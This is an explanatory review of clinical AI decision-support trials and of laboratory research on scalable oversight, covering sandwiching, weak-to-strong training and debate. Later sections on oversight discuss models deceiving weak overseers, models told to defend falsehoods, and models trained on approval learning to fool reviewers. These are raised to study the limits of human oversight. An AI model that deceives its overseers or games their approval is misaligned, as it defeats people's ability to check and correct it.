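Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the group with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the group without it (2.0%). But after statistical adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, plausible range 0.55 to 1.08). The result is compatible with a substantial benefit, no effect or a slight harm.

### How the raw and adjusted figures can disagree

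Clinicians without the tool did slightly better in the raw figures, but those with it did better after adjustment. This can happen when the two groups see their patients in different clinics. The researchers randomised clinicians, not clinics, and patients at some clinics were split very unevenly between the two groups. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585.

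The next table uses patient numbers close to those, with invented failure rates:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 20 of 400 (5.0%) | 44 of 1,100 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 12 of 600 (2.0%) | 1 of 100 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 32 of 1,000 (3.2%) | 45 of 1,200 (3.8%) |

The tool lowers the failure rate by one percentage point in each clinic, but the combined rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients it was used for attended the clinic where more patients fail to recover. This is called Simpson's paradox. A single busy clinician with many failures could distort the raw figures in the same way.

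The adjusted analysis mostly avoids this by comparing patients within the same clinic and allowing for differences between clinicians. The researchers had also chosen it as their main analysis, so it deserves more weight than the raw percentages. Its estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the statistical model pulls the clinics' estimates towards one another and a typical clinic had only about 12 of the 196 failures.

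If the tool had no effect, chance would produce an adjusted difference at least this large about 13% of the time. After further adjustment for patients' age, sex and diagnosis, the time of the visit and the clinician's experience, the odds ratio was 0.72, and its range again just included no effect.

### A benefit too small for the trial to find

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. A smaller benefit needs far more patients, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p₁* to *p₂*, researchers need roughly:

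*patients per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²*

The researchers allowed for similarities among patients of the same clinician by multiplying by 1.5, and for a loss of 10% of patients. With the same allowances, the formula gives these totals:

| Fall in the failure rate | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|
| 2% to 1% | 7,700 |
| 2% to 1.5% | 36,000 |
| 2% to 1.7% | 105,000 |
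| 2% to 1.9% | 1,000,000 |

The trial enrolled 9,691 patients. Its best estimate of the benefit was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which matches the second row. If that is the true effect, a trial of this size had about a one-in-three chance of detecting it.

Even five per 1,000 may be optimistic. By the earlier study's figures, clinicians made a treatment error in about 55% of visits without the tool and 48% with it. If errors caused every treatment failure, and the tool prevented harmful and harmless errors equally often, this 13% relative drop in errors would lower the failure rate from 2% to about 1.7%. If an error doubled a patient's risk of failure, the rate would fall to 1.9%. The tool could lower the rate below 1.7% only by preventing the most dangerous errors more often than the rest. It may do so, since its red alerts are meant for serious problems, but the error counts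 don't show whether it does.

Most errors evidently do little harm within two weeks. More than half of the visits had a treatment error, yet about 98% of patients in the trial recovered without a recorded failure. But some errors take longer to do harm. Missing high blood pressure, for example, may contribute to a stroke ten years later, which a phone call after 14 days would not detect.

Penda's clinics may also have had less room to improve than most, because they already audited their clinicians and gave them feedback. Clinicians in the two groups shared buildings and could pass on what they had learned. Many in the group without the tool had probably used it during the earlier rollout. All of this would make the benefit look smaller than it might be elsewhere.

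### Notes, prescriptions and spending

The notes did improve in the trial. A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes were each about 1.7 times as high with the tool. But the researchers found no clear improvement in specific decisions about antibiotics for fever, malaria treatment, or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure. The estimate for starting blood pressure treatment pointed toward worse performance with the tool.

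These comparisons covered fewer patients, so they may have missed real improvements. They still make it more likely that part of the gain was in what clinicians wrote. The clinicians also fully followed only a fifth of the red alerts the panel reviewed, so much of the advice could not have helped.

Drug spending offers slight evidence that the tool changed treatment. After adjustment, patients whose clinicians had the tool spent about 15 US cents less on antibiotics, out of an average of nearly four dollars, while running the model cost 4 cents per patient. The clinicians may have prescribed fewer antibiotics or just cheaper ones. The researchers chose this comparison after seeing the main results and tested several categories of drug, so the finding needs confirming.

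The trial offers limited reassurance about serious harm. There were 14 deaths or hospital admissions in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it. With so few events, the data are compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to nearly a doubling. Agweyu and colleagues say that detecting modest differences in events this rare would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Blood pressure in Lesotho's villages

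The Lesotho trial, which had 547 patients, showed a clear benefit. Gerber and colleagues randomly divided 103 villages into two groups, and the villages' community health workers screened adults at home for high blood pressure. In one group, the worker treated people whose pressure was 140/90 or above. In the other, she advised them on diet and exercise and referred them to the nearest health facility. All the workers had a week of training in research procedures and in diagnosing high blood pressure, and those who would treat patients had two more days.

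A tablet app guided the worker to prescribe a single pill combining two blood pressure drugs, amlodipine and hydrochlorothiazide, in a low or high dose. She measured the patient's blood pressure at later visits and could raise the dose if it was still too high. The app prompted her to refer anyone whose pressure stayed high on the higher dose, or who had side effects, a reason not to take the drugs, or warning signs of a more serious condition.

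After 12 months, 156 of 271 people (58%) in the treatment villages had their blood pressure under control, compared with 130 of 272 (48%) in the referral villages. The adjusted odds ratio was 1.52, with a confidence interval of 1.01 to 2.29, which only just excludes no effect. Systolic pressure, the first number in a blood pressure reading, was about 4 points lower in the treatment villages after adjustment. Three people died in the treatment villages and six in the referral villages. Nine people in the treatment villages had swollen ankles from amlodipine, but the swelling went away when they changed drugs.

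The researchers counted people without a final measurement as uncontrolled. The treatment villages had more of these people (44 compared with 34), so that choice made the tool look less effective. Among people with a final measurement, 69% had controlled blood pressure in the treatment villages and 55% in the referral villages.

A more serious weakness is that the workers who gave the treatment also measured its result. They used automatic cuffs, and the app averaged the last two of three readings, which left little room for rounding in the treatment's favor. But a worker who wanted the treatment to succeed could still have taken more care to let a patient rest before the reading.

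The sister trial on diabetes, *Community health worker-led versus facility-based type 2 diabetes care in rural Lesotho* (Gerber, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), avoided that problem by having separate study staff measure HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the past few months. The app guided workers to start metformin at 500 milligrams a day, raise the dose weekly up to 2,000 milligrams, and lower it if blood sugar dropped too far. If blood sugar stayed high on the full dose, the worker referred the patient.

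After a year, average HbA1c was 6.5% in the treatment villages and 7.1% in the referral villages. The adjusted difference was 0.46 points in favour of the treatment villages, but the plausible range was from a benefit of 1.14 points to a harm of 0.22. Only 103 people qualified for the main analysis, fewer than half of the planned 240, because diabetes that met the trial's criteria was rarer than expected. A difference of 0.46 points would matter to patients. The trial can't establish that the difference is real, although the result is in the same direction as the blood pressure trial's.

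### Protocols for sick children

ePOCT+, the tablet protocol for sick children, has changed treatment more than any other tool in these trials. Tan, Kavishe and colleagues (2023), in *A digital health algorithm to guide antibiotic prescription in pediatric outpatient care*, randomly gave it to 20 of 40 health facilities in Tanzania. Most of the clinicians were nurses or clinical officers. With the tool, they prescribed antibiotics in 23% of first visits, compared with 70% in the other facilities.

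The researchers wanted to show that the children did no worse with fewer antibiotics; they did not expect faster recovery. They had decided in advance to accept the tool only if the data ruled out a 30% rise in clinical failure. Clinical failure meant that, after a week, the caregiver reported no improvement or an unplanned hospital stay. The failure rate was 3.7% with the tool and 3.8% without it, and the plausible range for the tool's effect ran from 15% fewer failures to 10% more.

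Clinicians did not complete the protocol for about a quarter of the children. When Tan and colleagues assumed that every child with no recorded treatment had received an antibiotic, the gap was still 34 percentage points. Besides the software, the facilities with ePOCT+ got a blood test for inflammation, a haemoglobin test, devices to measure blood oxygen, visits from mentors and a comparison of their prescribing with other facilities'. The trial can't show how much of the change came from each part.

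In Rwanda, the same approach also cut antibiotic prescribing sharply, but the safety results are less reassuring. *Effectiveness of a digital clinical decision support algorithm for guiding antibiotic prescribing* reports that, among all children whose families the researchers reached, clinical failure was 14% higher with the tool after adjustment, still within the 30% limit. Hospital stays were nearly twice as common (1.9% compared with 1.1%). The researchers had assigned health centres by location, not at random, and suspect that the first centres to use the tool saw sicker children. When the remaining centres later adopted it, hospital stays there rose by about a third after adjustment, a smaller increase.

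The Rwandan nurses rejected about a quarter of the diagnoses that the tool proposed, and about a quarter of the antibiotics they prescribed were their own additions. The researchers treat these additions mainly as a failure to follow the protocol, but some may have been good decisions about children who looked sicker than the answers entered on the tablet suggested. Simply comparing how the children recovered would not settle this, because nurses probably added antibiotics for the sickest ones.

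Better detection also helps only if somebody can act on it. *Effectiveness of introducing pulse oximetry and clinical decision support algorithms* (Beynon, Mhalu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial covering 157,677 children in India and Tanzania. The researchers gave some health facilities pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, and gave some of the Tanzanian facilities a decision protocol as well. They expected fewer deaths and fewer late or unplanned hospital admissions, but found no reduction from the oximeters, with or without the protocol. Among children aged two months or more, these events were slightly more common with the oximeters alone (0.3% compared with 0.1%). Beynon and colleagues point to the difficulty of reaching a hospital, shortages of oxygen and the quality of hospital care. In Rwanda, fewer than 15% of the children whom nurses referred were in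 hospital within a week.

### Why Lesotho came out differently

The trials differ in several ways at once:

| Trial | Problems covered | Care without the tool | Main patient outcome without the tool | Did patients do better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya, AI Consult | Almost any illness | Clinical officer | 2% had treatment failure | No clear difference |
| Lesotho, blood pressure | One condition | Referral to a clinic | 48% had controlled pressure | Yes |
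| Lesotho, diabetes | One condition | Referral to a clinic | Average HbA1c 7.1% | Uncertain |
| Tanzania, ePOCT+ | Childhood illnesses | Nurse or clinical officer | 4% had clinical failure | No, but far fewer got antibiotics |
| India and Tanzania, oximeters | Childhood illnesses | Usual clinic staff | About 0.1% had a severe complication | No |

Part of the contrast is statistical. Half of the patients in Lesotho's referral villages still had high blood pressure after a year, which left room for an improvement large enough to detect. Even a perfect tool could have lowered Kenya's failure rate by only two percentage points.

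The task in Lesotho also suited someone with little training. The worker had one pill, two doses and a target reading. If the first dose was too low, she could see that from the next reading and correct it without knowing how the drugs work. By contrast, a clinical officer in Nairobi who chooses the wrong treatment for a cough may never see the patient again, and so may not learn of the mistake.

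The care patients got without the tool probably mattered most. Many people in the referral villages did not get treatment. Of those who were not taking blood pressure drugs at the start, 88% in the treatment villages had started them within a year, compared with 37% in the referral villages. The diabetes trial had a similar gap, 81% compared with 41%. In Kenya, by contrast, every patient in the comparison group saw a trained clinician. The ePOCT+ trials fit this pattern too, because their fixed protocol changed what trained staff prescribed but did not make children recover faster.

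Lack of care may not be the whole explanation. Among people in Lesotho who had at least one visit about their blood pressure, 60% had it under control with the village workers, compared with 46% with the clinics. This comparison is weaker than the main one because far more people in the treatment villages had such a visit, and the two groups were no longer alike. A Chinese trial that Gerber and colleagues discuss provides stronger support. It involved 33,995 people and compared care from village doctors, who prescribed and adjusted blood pressure drugs themselves, with an improved version of usual care. Systolic pressure fell by an average of 14.5 points, and there were fewer deaths and cardiovascular events such as heart attacks. But patients also received home monitors and cheap or free drugs, and the doctors had far more training than Lesotho's village workers.

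So far, there is less evidence that AI tools help patients. In *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*, Jain, Wu and Wang (2026) found ten studies that tested AI tools with clinicians and real patients. Their search covered studies published up to the end of 2025, before the Kenyan trial came out. Some tools helped clinicians find more disease. One that read heart tracings raised the share of patients newly diagnosed with a weakly pumping heart from 1.6% to 2.1%.

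Only two of the ten studies measured outcomes such as symptoms or function, and neither found a benefit. Among 184 children with asthma, 12% had an attack with the tool and 15% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Among 724 adults who saw a physiotherapist for muscle or joint pain, 60% improved in everyday function with the tool and 70% without it. That difference is unlikely to be chance, but it was smaller than the researchers had said would matter. The physiotherapists made little use of the tool, mainly to support what they already did. Jain and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence on patients' outcomes as low, and found that studies rarely measured over-reliance or other harms.

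### The missing group

None of these trials shows what the overseer adds. They compare a worker who has a tool with a worker who lacks it, or with referral to a clinic. To isolate the overseer's contribution, researchers would need a third group in which workers carry out the tool's advice whether or not they agree with it. They could then calculate two differences:

*what the tool adds = result with both − result with the worker alone*

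*what the overseer adds = result with both − result with the tool alone*

Suppose 48% of patients have controlled blood pressure when workers use a paper guideline, 58% when they use an app and may override it, and 60% when they must follow the app. The app with overrides improves on the paper guideline by 10 percentage points, but allowing overrides lowers the app's benefit by 2 points. With only the first two groups, researchers would find the 10-point gain but could not detect the 2-point loss.

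In the "tool alone" group, a worker would still visit the patient, because someone has to take the reading and hand over the pills. The worker could not change the app's decision, except to stop treatment for reasons on a short safety list, with a doctor available by phone. Researchers should randomise whole villages, so that no worker has to switch between rules, and send a different person to measure the result. The trial in India and Tanzania shows that three groups are feasible on a large scale, though its groups separated the effect of the oximeter from that of the protocol, not the effect of the tool from that of its overseer.

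Such a trial would have to measure a common outcome, because the overseer's effect on one as rare as treatment failure in Kenya would probably be too small to detect. Even for blood pressure control, detecting a difference of 5 percentage points would take about 2,000 people per group, compared with about 270 in the Lesotho trial.

A cheaper design would randomise only the disagreements. Whenever a worker wanted to override the app, a random draw would determine whether her choice or the app's went ahead. If she disagreed in one case out of ten, a one-point difference across all patients would be a ten-point difference among those cases. This would be ethical only where both choices were acceptable care, such as raising a dose now or waiting a month. For more dangerous decisions, researchers would have to use actors playing patients or written cases.

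### Village doctors in Guizhou

A trial in China will soon test a general AI tool in the kind of clinic that the Kenyan research leaves out. Lin and Yuan (2026), in *AI-Assisted Village Doctors and Rural Primary Healthcare*, registered a plan to cover all 140 villages of a mountainous county in Guizhou province, with about 210 village doctors. In 70 villages, the doctors will receive training and support in using Ant AFu, a health app from the Chinese company Ant Group. In half of those villages, the researchers will also encourage villagers to use the app themselves. Doctors in the other 70 will carry on as before and get the training later. The intervention was due to begin in August 2026, and the study is due to end in September 2028.

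The researchers will send actors posing as patients to the clinics unannounced, audit the doctors' records and phone about 1,400 real patients to ask about their recovery. If only 2% of those patients do badly, as in Kenya, there will be about 28 such cases, too few for a useful comparison. Measures of symptoms should be more informative. Lin and Yuan also plan to take the app away from a randomly chosen group of the trained doctors for a time and check whether any improvement lasts. This would directly test whether doctors learn from the app or lose skills by relying on it, a test that rural health care has lacked.

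The plan has no group in which doctors must follow the app. Villagers who consult it themselves come closest, but they can also see the doctor and decide whom to believe. The actors' visits could still provide some evidence about oversight, because the researchers will know the right diagnosis for each visit. If Ant's records include the answers the app gave during those visits, the researchers could count how many wrong answers the village doctors rejected.

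## What the findings say about overseeing AI systems stronger than their supervisors

The trials with patients could not separate the overseer's contribution from the tool's. AI safety researchers have tried to measure the overseer's contribution in the laboratory. They can't yet study the case that worries them most, in which the system knows more than any human, so they use a substitute called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. In sandwiching, the model knows more about a subject than its supervisors but less than specialists. The supervisors try to get reliable answers from the model without help from the specialists, who mark the results at the end.

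In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) illustrate the design by asking whether people with no clinical training could get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

The researchers used exam questions with known answers in their own experiment, so they needed no specialists. People working alone got 57% right, the model got at most 66%, and people who could chat with the model got 75%. This was encouraging, but the human scores come from only four people. The researchers left out a fifth, who scored 84% without help and so probably knew more than the model. They also showed participants the correct answer after each question, which nobody could do if the questions were beyond every human expert.

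Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, later reanalysed these data and found that participants did worse when they had more than one exchange with the model. This may be because they talked longest about the hardest questions, but Recchia and colleagues suspect that many answered when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. This strategy doesn't require anyone to recognise a wrong answer, and it helps less as models learn more, because it depends on people knowing things the model doesn't.

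### Weak teachers and strong students

Other researchers replace the human supervisor with a weaker model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of the much older GPT-2. With an adjustment to the training method, GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, so the student outperformed its teacher. Researchers score such experiments by how much of the possible improvement the student achieves:

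*performance gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (student's best possible score − teacher's score)*

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports a much higher score on this measure. Two human researchers spent seven days on existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap between two small models. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic also tried the best method on a larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using its production training system, and found no significant improvement.

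These results have little bearing on a clinic. A student model learns from thousands of labels, so the teacher's random mistakes can partly cancel out. A clinical officer has to accept or reject one prescription, and nothing corrects her mistake before the patient takes the pills.

### One adviser or two

In a third design, called debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer and the judge can question it. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. Many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that judges gave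 more accurate answers when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was stronger. The same year, Kenton and colleagues found that debate did not consistently help AI judges when the debaters had no hidden text.

Two newer studies tested people who started with mistaken beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge whether claims about COVID-19 were true. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. GPT-4o supplied arguments with sources. The share of right answers rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates, and went from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 sessions with a single adviser.

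The second pair of figures combines two large changes that cancelled out. The share of right answers rose from 62% to 84% when the adviser argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for a falsehood. Of the judges who had been right before a wrong adviser contradicted them, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 507 people. Participants answered questions about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half began with a false belief about the topic. Claude Opus 4.5 played the advisers. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

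The improvement with debate is unlikely to be due to chance. But with about 90 judges in the debate group, their final score of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Chance could also explain the gap between the two groups' final scores. Debate changed more beliefs from wrong to right than from right to wrong, but the judges were still unreliable. Pooling several judges' answers and giving more weight to confident ones raised the score to 65.3%. Replacing the people with AI judges gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance.

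In these experiments the single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues tested a more familiar situation, in which the model gives its own answer and people know that it is usually right. They gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and an invented language, Lojban. The model's answer was right for three of the four. People scored 55% alone and 71% after talking to the model, but would have scored 75% by copying its answers.

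More time did not solve the problem. In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each one online after reading GPT-4's answer. They scored 73 to 74%, again slightly below the model's 75%. Their research made them more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each right answer did not prevent this. Ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer also averaged 73%, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers.

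### The clinic as a single-adviser experiment

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the same position as a judge under consultancy. Health workers fit this description well, since the worker is the non-expert, the tool is the stronger model, and a physician or laboratory test later provides the expert check. Abaluck and colleagues followed the sandwiching design in Kano without using the name, since the workers revised their plans without a physician's help and a physician graded the plans afterwards.

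The next table compares results from the clinics with those from two laboratory studies. The laboratory figures are calculated from the studies' published results, and in those studies "followed" means that the person's final answer matched the adviser's.

| Overseers | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online participants with GPT-3.5 (Recchia and colleagues) | 82% | 62.5% | about 20 points |
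| Judges of COVID-19 claims with one adviser (Rahman and colleagues) | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| ASHAs judging a mock chatbot in Rajasthan | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Kenyan clinical officers, counting partly followed alerts | 78% | 60% | 18 points |
| Kano health workers | 37% | 34% | 4 points |

The first four rows are very similar, though some of that must be coincidence, because the tasks and errors were so different. The laboratory figures also look better than they should, because when there are only two possible answers, people often agree with the adviser just by giving their own opinion. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' study would have scored about 23 points if they had ignored the adviser, so listening to it did not help them tell true claims from false ones.

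Clinical work involves conditions that laboratory studies rarely reproduce. A clinical officer in Nairobi sees patients all day while more wait, uses the same tool for months, and knows that a mistake could injure someone. Recchia and colleagues' first participants had about seven minutes for each question and did not examine patients.

Laboratory researchers control the advice and usually know the right answer, whereas the Kano physicians would have missed most of the anaemia. But even laboratory answers can be doubtful. Carro and colleagues, for example, wrote their own true and false statements, and no subject specialist checked them.

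### What carries over from the clinic

The best-supported lesson is that approval by someone who knows less than the system is weak evidence that an answer is right. Suppose a tool gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and people accept 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. They approve 76 answers, of which 12, or about 16%, are wrong. That is only slightly better than the 20% error rate without an overseer. If these rates held, a company that let an AI system act whenever a non-expert approved would get about the same protection.

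Users' satisfaction doesn't provide the missing evidence. The Kano workers nearly always found the advice helpful, although their physicians saw little improvement, and Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew surer of wrong answers. But confidence was informative among Carro and colleagues' human judges. Those who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. That may be because a judge in a debate sees the case against each answer, while a single adviser gives her reasons to feel sure whether or not the answer is right.

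The Kano academics, who had not met the patients, rated the assisted plans more highly than the physicians did. People who rate AI systems during training often see only what the system wrote, so they too may reward a convincing record. We can't tell how often this happens, partly because the academics may have been right about blood pressure. But developers could compare ratings of the text with ratings by someone who has examined the underlying facts, as the Kano study did.

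### Where the comparison breaks down

The tools in these clinics were often no better than the experts on site. In Kano, the model's suggestions about drugs and tests moved workers' plans away from the physician's plan about as often as towards it. The workers had a fallible adviser, so the study is weaker evidence of what they would do with one that was nearly always right.

This could make the Kano result more worrying, since people who can't filter out a mediocre adviser's mistakes may do even worse with an excellent adviser, whose mistakes are subtler. Some support comes from Engels and colleagues, who tested oversight in four games in 2025, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that success rates in those tests fell under every method as the overseen system grew stronger. But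 a stronger model can also give its overseer better help. Carro and colleagues cite the same paper for the finding that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at recognising right answers. A method that fails with a mediocre model might therefore work with a good one.

The clinical tools also made mistakes without any intent to deceive, and clinicians could easily notice some of them, such as misread abbreviations. A system trying to get a harmful answer approved would choose one whose harm its overseer was likely to miss. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, people reached the right answer in 72 conversations although the model's initial answer was wrong. In 40 of these, they had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against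 a competent deceiver. Consultancy experiments come closer to that case because researchers instruct the model to defend a falsehood. In those experiments, about half of the judges who started with the right answer abandoned it.

Clinic workers who are unsure can also refer the patient, and the Kano workers said they would normally have referred most of theirs. Once an AI system knows more than every human expert, overseers would have nobody more knowledgeable to ask. They would depend on checks that don't require knowing more than the system, such as Njeri using her stethoscope, the Lesotho workers measuring blood pressure again, or an engineer testing a part that an AI system designed. Such checks are less useful for decisions whose results appear years later, or that nobody can safely try out.

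The clinical results may also understate how well human oversight can work in training models, because developers can collect many judgements of the same answer. If 82% of people accept a right answer and 62.5% accept a wrong one, a hundred independent reviewers would distinguish the two about 98% of the time, provided the developer approved only answers that around 73% or more of them accepted. A simple majority vote would approve nearly every wrong answer.

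That calculation holds only if all wrong answers are equally convincing. Some would fool almost everyone, and a model trained on the reviewers' approval would learn to produce more of them. Adding reviewers doesn't help if they all share the same misconception, as several nurse-midwives can about iron tablets.

### What a better tool does to a weak overseer

The Kenyan studies of AI Consult used GPT-4o. Newer models are better, which makes their advice harder for an overseer to improve on. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 pieces of advice if clinicians kept following 78% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice. The last column gives the ratio of harm from a wrong piece to benefit from a right piece above which the clinicians' filtering does better than following everything.

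| Wrong pieces per 1,000 | Errors stopped | Good advice lost | Harm needed for filtering to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 100 | 165 | 1.7 times |
| 100 | 40 | 198 | 5 times |
| 44 (as in Kenya) | 18 | 210 | 12 times |
| 10 | 4 | 218 | 54 times |
| 1 | 0.4 | 220 | 550 times |

The clinicians are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones in every row, and only the tool changes. To remain useful, they would have to override it less often as it improved.

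Suppose a wrong piece of advice does 12 times as much harm as a right piece does good. By the earlier formula, if 10 pieces in every 1,000 were wrong and clinicians still stopped 40% of the errors, their review would do more good than harm only if they rejected fewer than 5% of the right pieces, instead of 22%. If they stopped only 20% of the errors, the limit would be about 2.4%.

Supervisors would probably stop fewer of a stronger system's mistakes. Developers can fix blunders such as misread abbreviations first, and the mistakes that remain are likely to look right to a well-informed reader. None of the clinical studies has compared how many mistakes supervisors stop with an older and a newer model, so the size of the effect is unknown.

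Each mistaken override would also tend to do more harm. When a worker overrides the tool, the patient gets the worker's plan instead of the tool's. If the tool is right in seven out of ten disagreements and the worker in the other three, ten overrides leave seven patients worse off and three better off, a net loss of four. If the tool is right in nine out of ten, the net loss is eight.

When errors are rarer, the worker also has less reason to look for them. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they expect to gain. In experiments with mazes, participants accepted fewer wrong answers when checking was easier or a right answer paid more. The experiments did not vary how often the AI was wrong, but the same reasoning applies. If a check takes two minutes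 and catches 40% of errors, a worker whose tool is wrong once in 20 cases spends 100 minutes checking for each error she catches. If the tool is wrong once in 100 cases, she spends 500 minutes, or more than eight hours. She could then sensibly skip most checks, unless the errors were very dangerous.

Some of an AI system's errors could kill someone, such as one that leaves a child's malaria untreated. For decisions with that risk, a weak overseer could be worth having even if the system makes only 10 errors per 1,000 decisions. A clinic could therefore have workers concentrate on those decisions instead of reviewing every reminder about diet.

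Another option is to send people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the machine. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7% of them correctly, while individual human raters averaged 75.1%. The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured how often its verdicts agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest agreement, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

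When the AI showed raters its verdict and reasoning, they did better if it was right and worse if it was wrong. When it showed them only search results and quotations from sources, they did better if it was right and no worse if it was wrong. The quotations gave raters something to check without telling them what to conclude. Overall accuracy with this help reached 91.3%.

These gains are modest, and they may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the cut-off that worked best on the same sentences they used to measure the gains. A more serious limitation is that the method misses mistakes the AI makes with confidence. By the published figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, and only about 111 were among the 280 sentences sent to people. No human would have seen the other 125. A clinic that used this method would also need to review a random sample of the AI's confident advice.

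The best division of work also changed as the raters gained experience. By a later round, their unaided accuracy had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped, and showing the AI's verdict with its reasoning and confidence made the raters less accurate than they were alone. A clinic would therefore have to repeat such tests as its workers learned and its tool improved.
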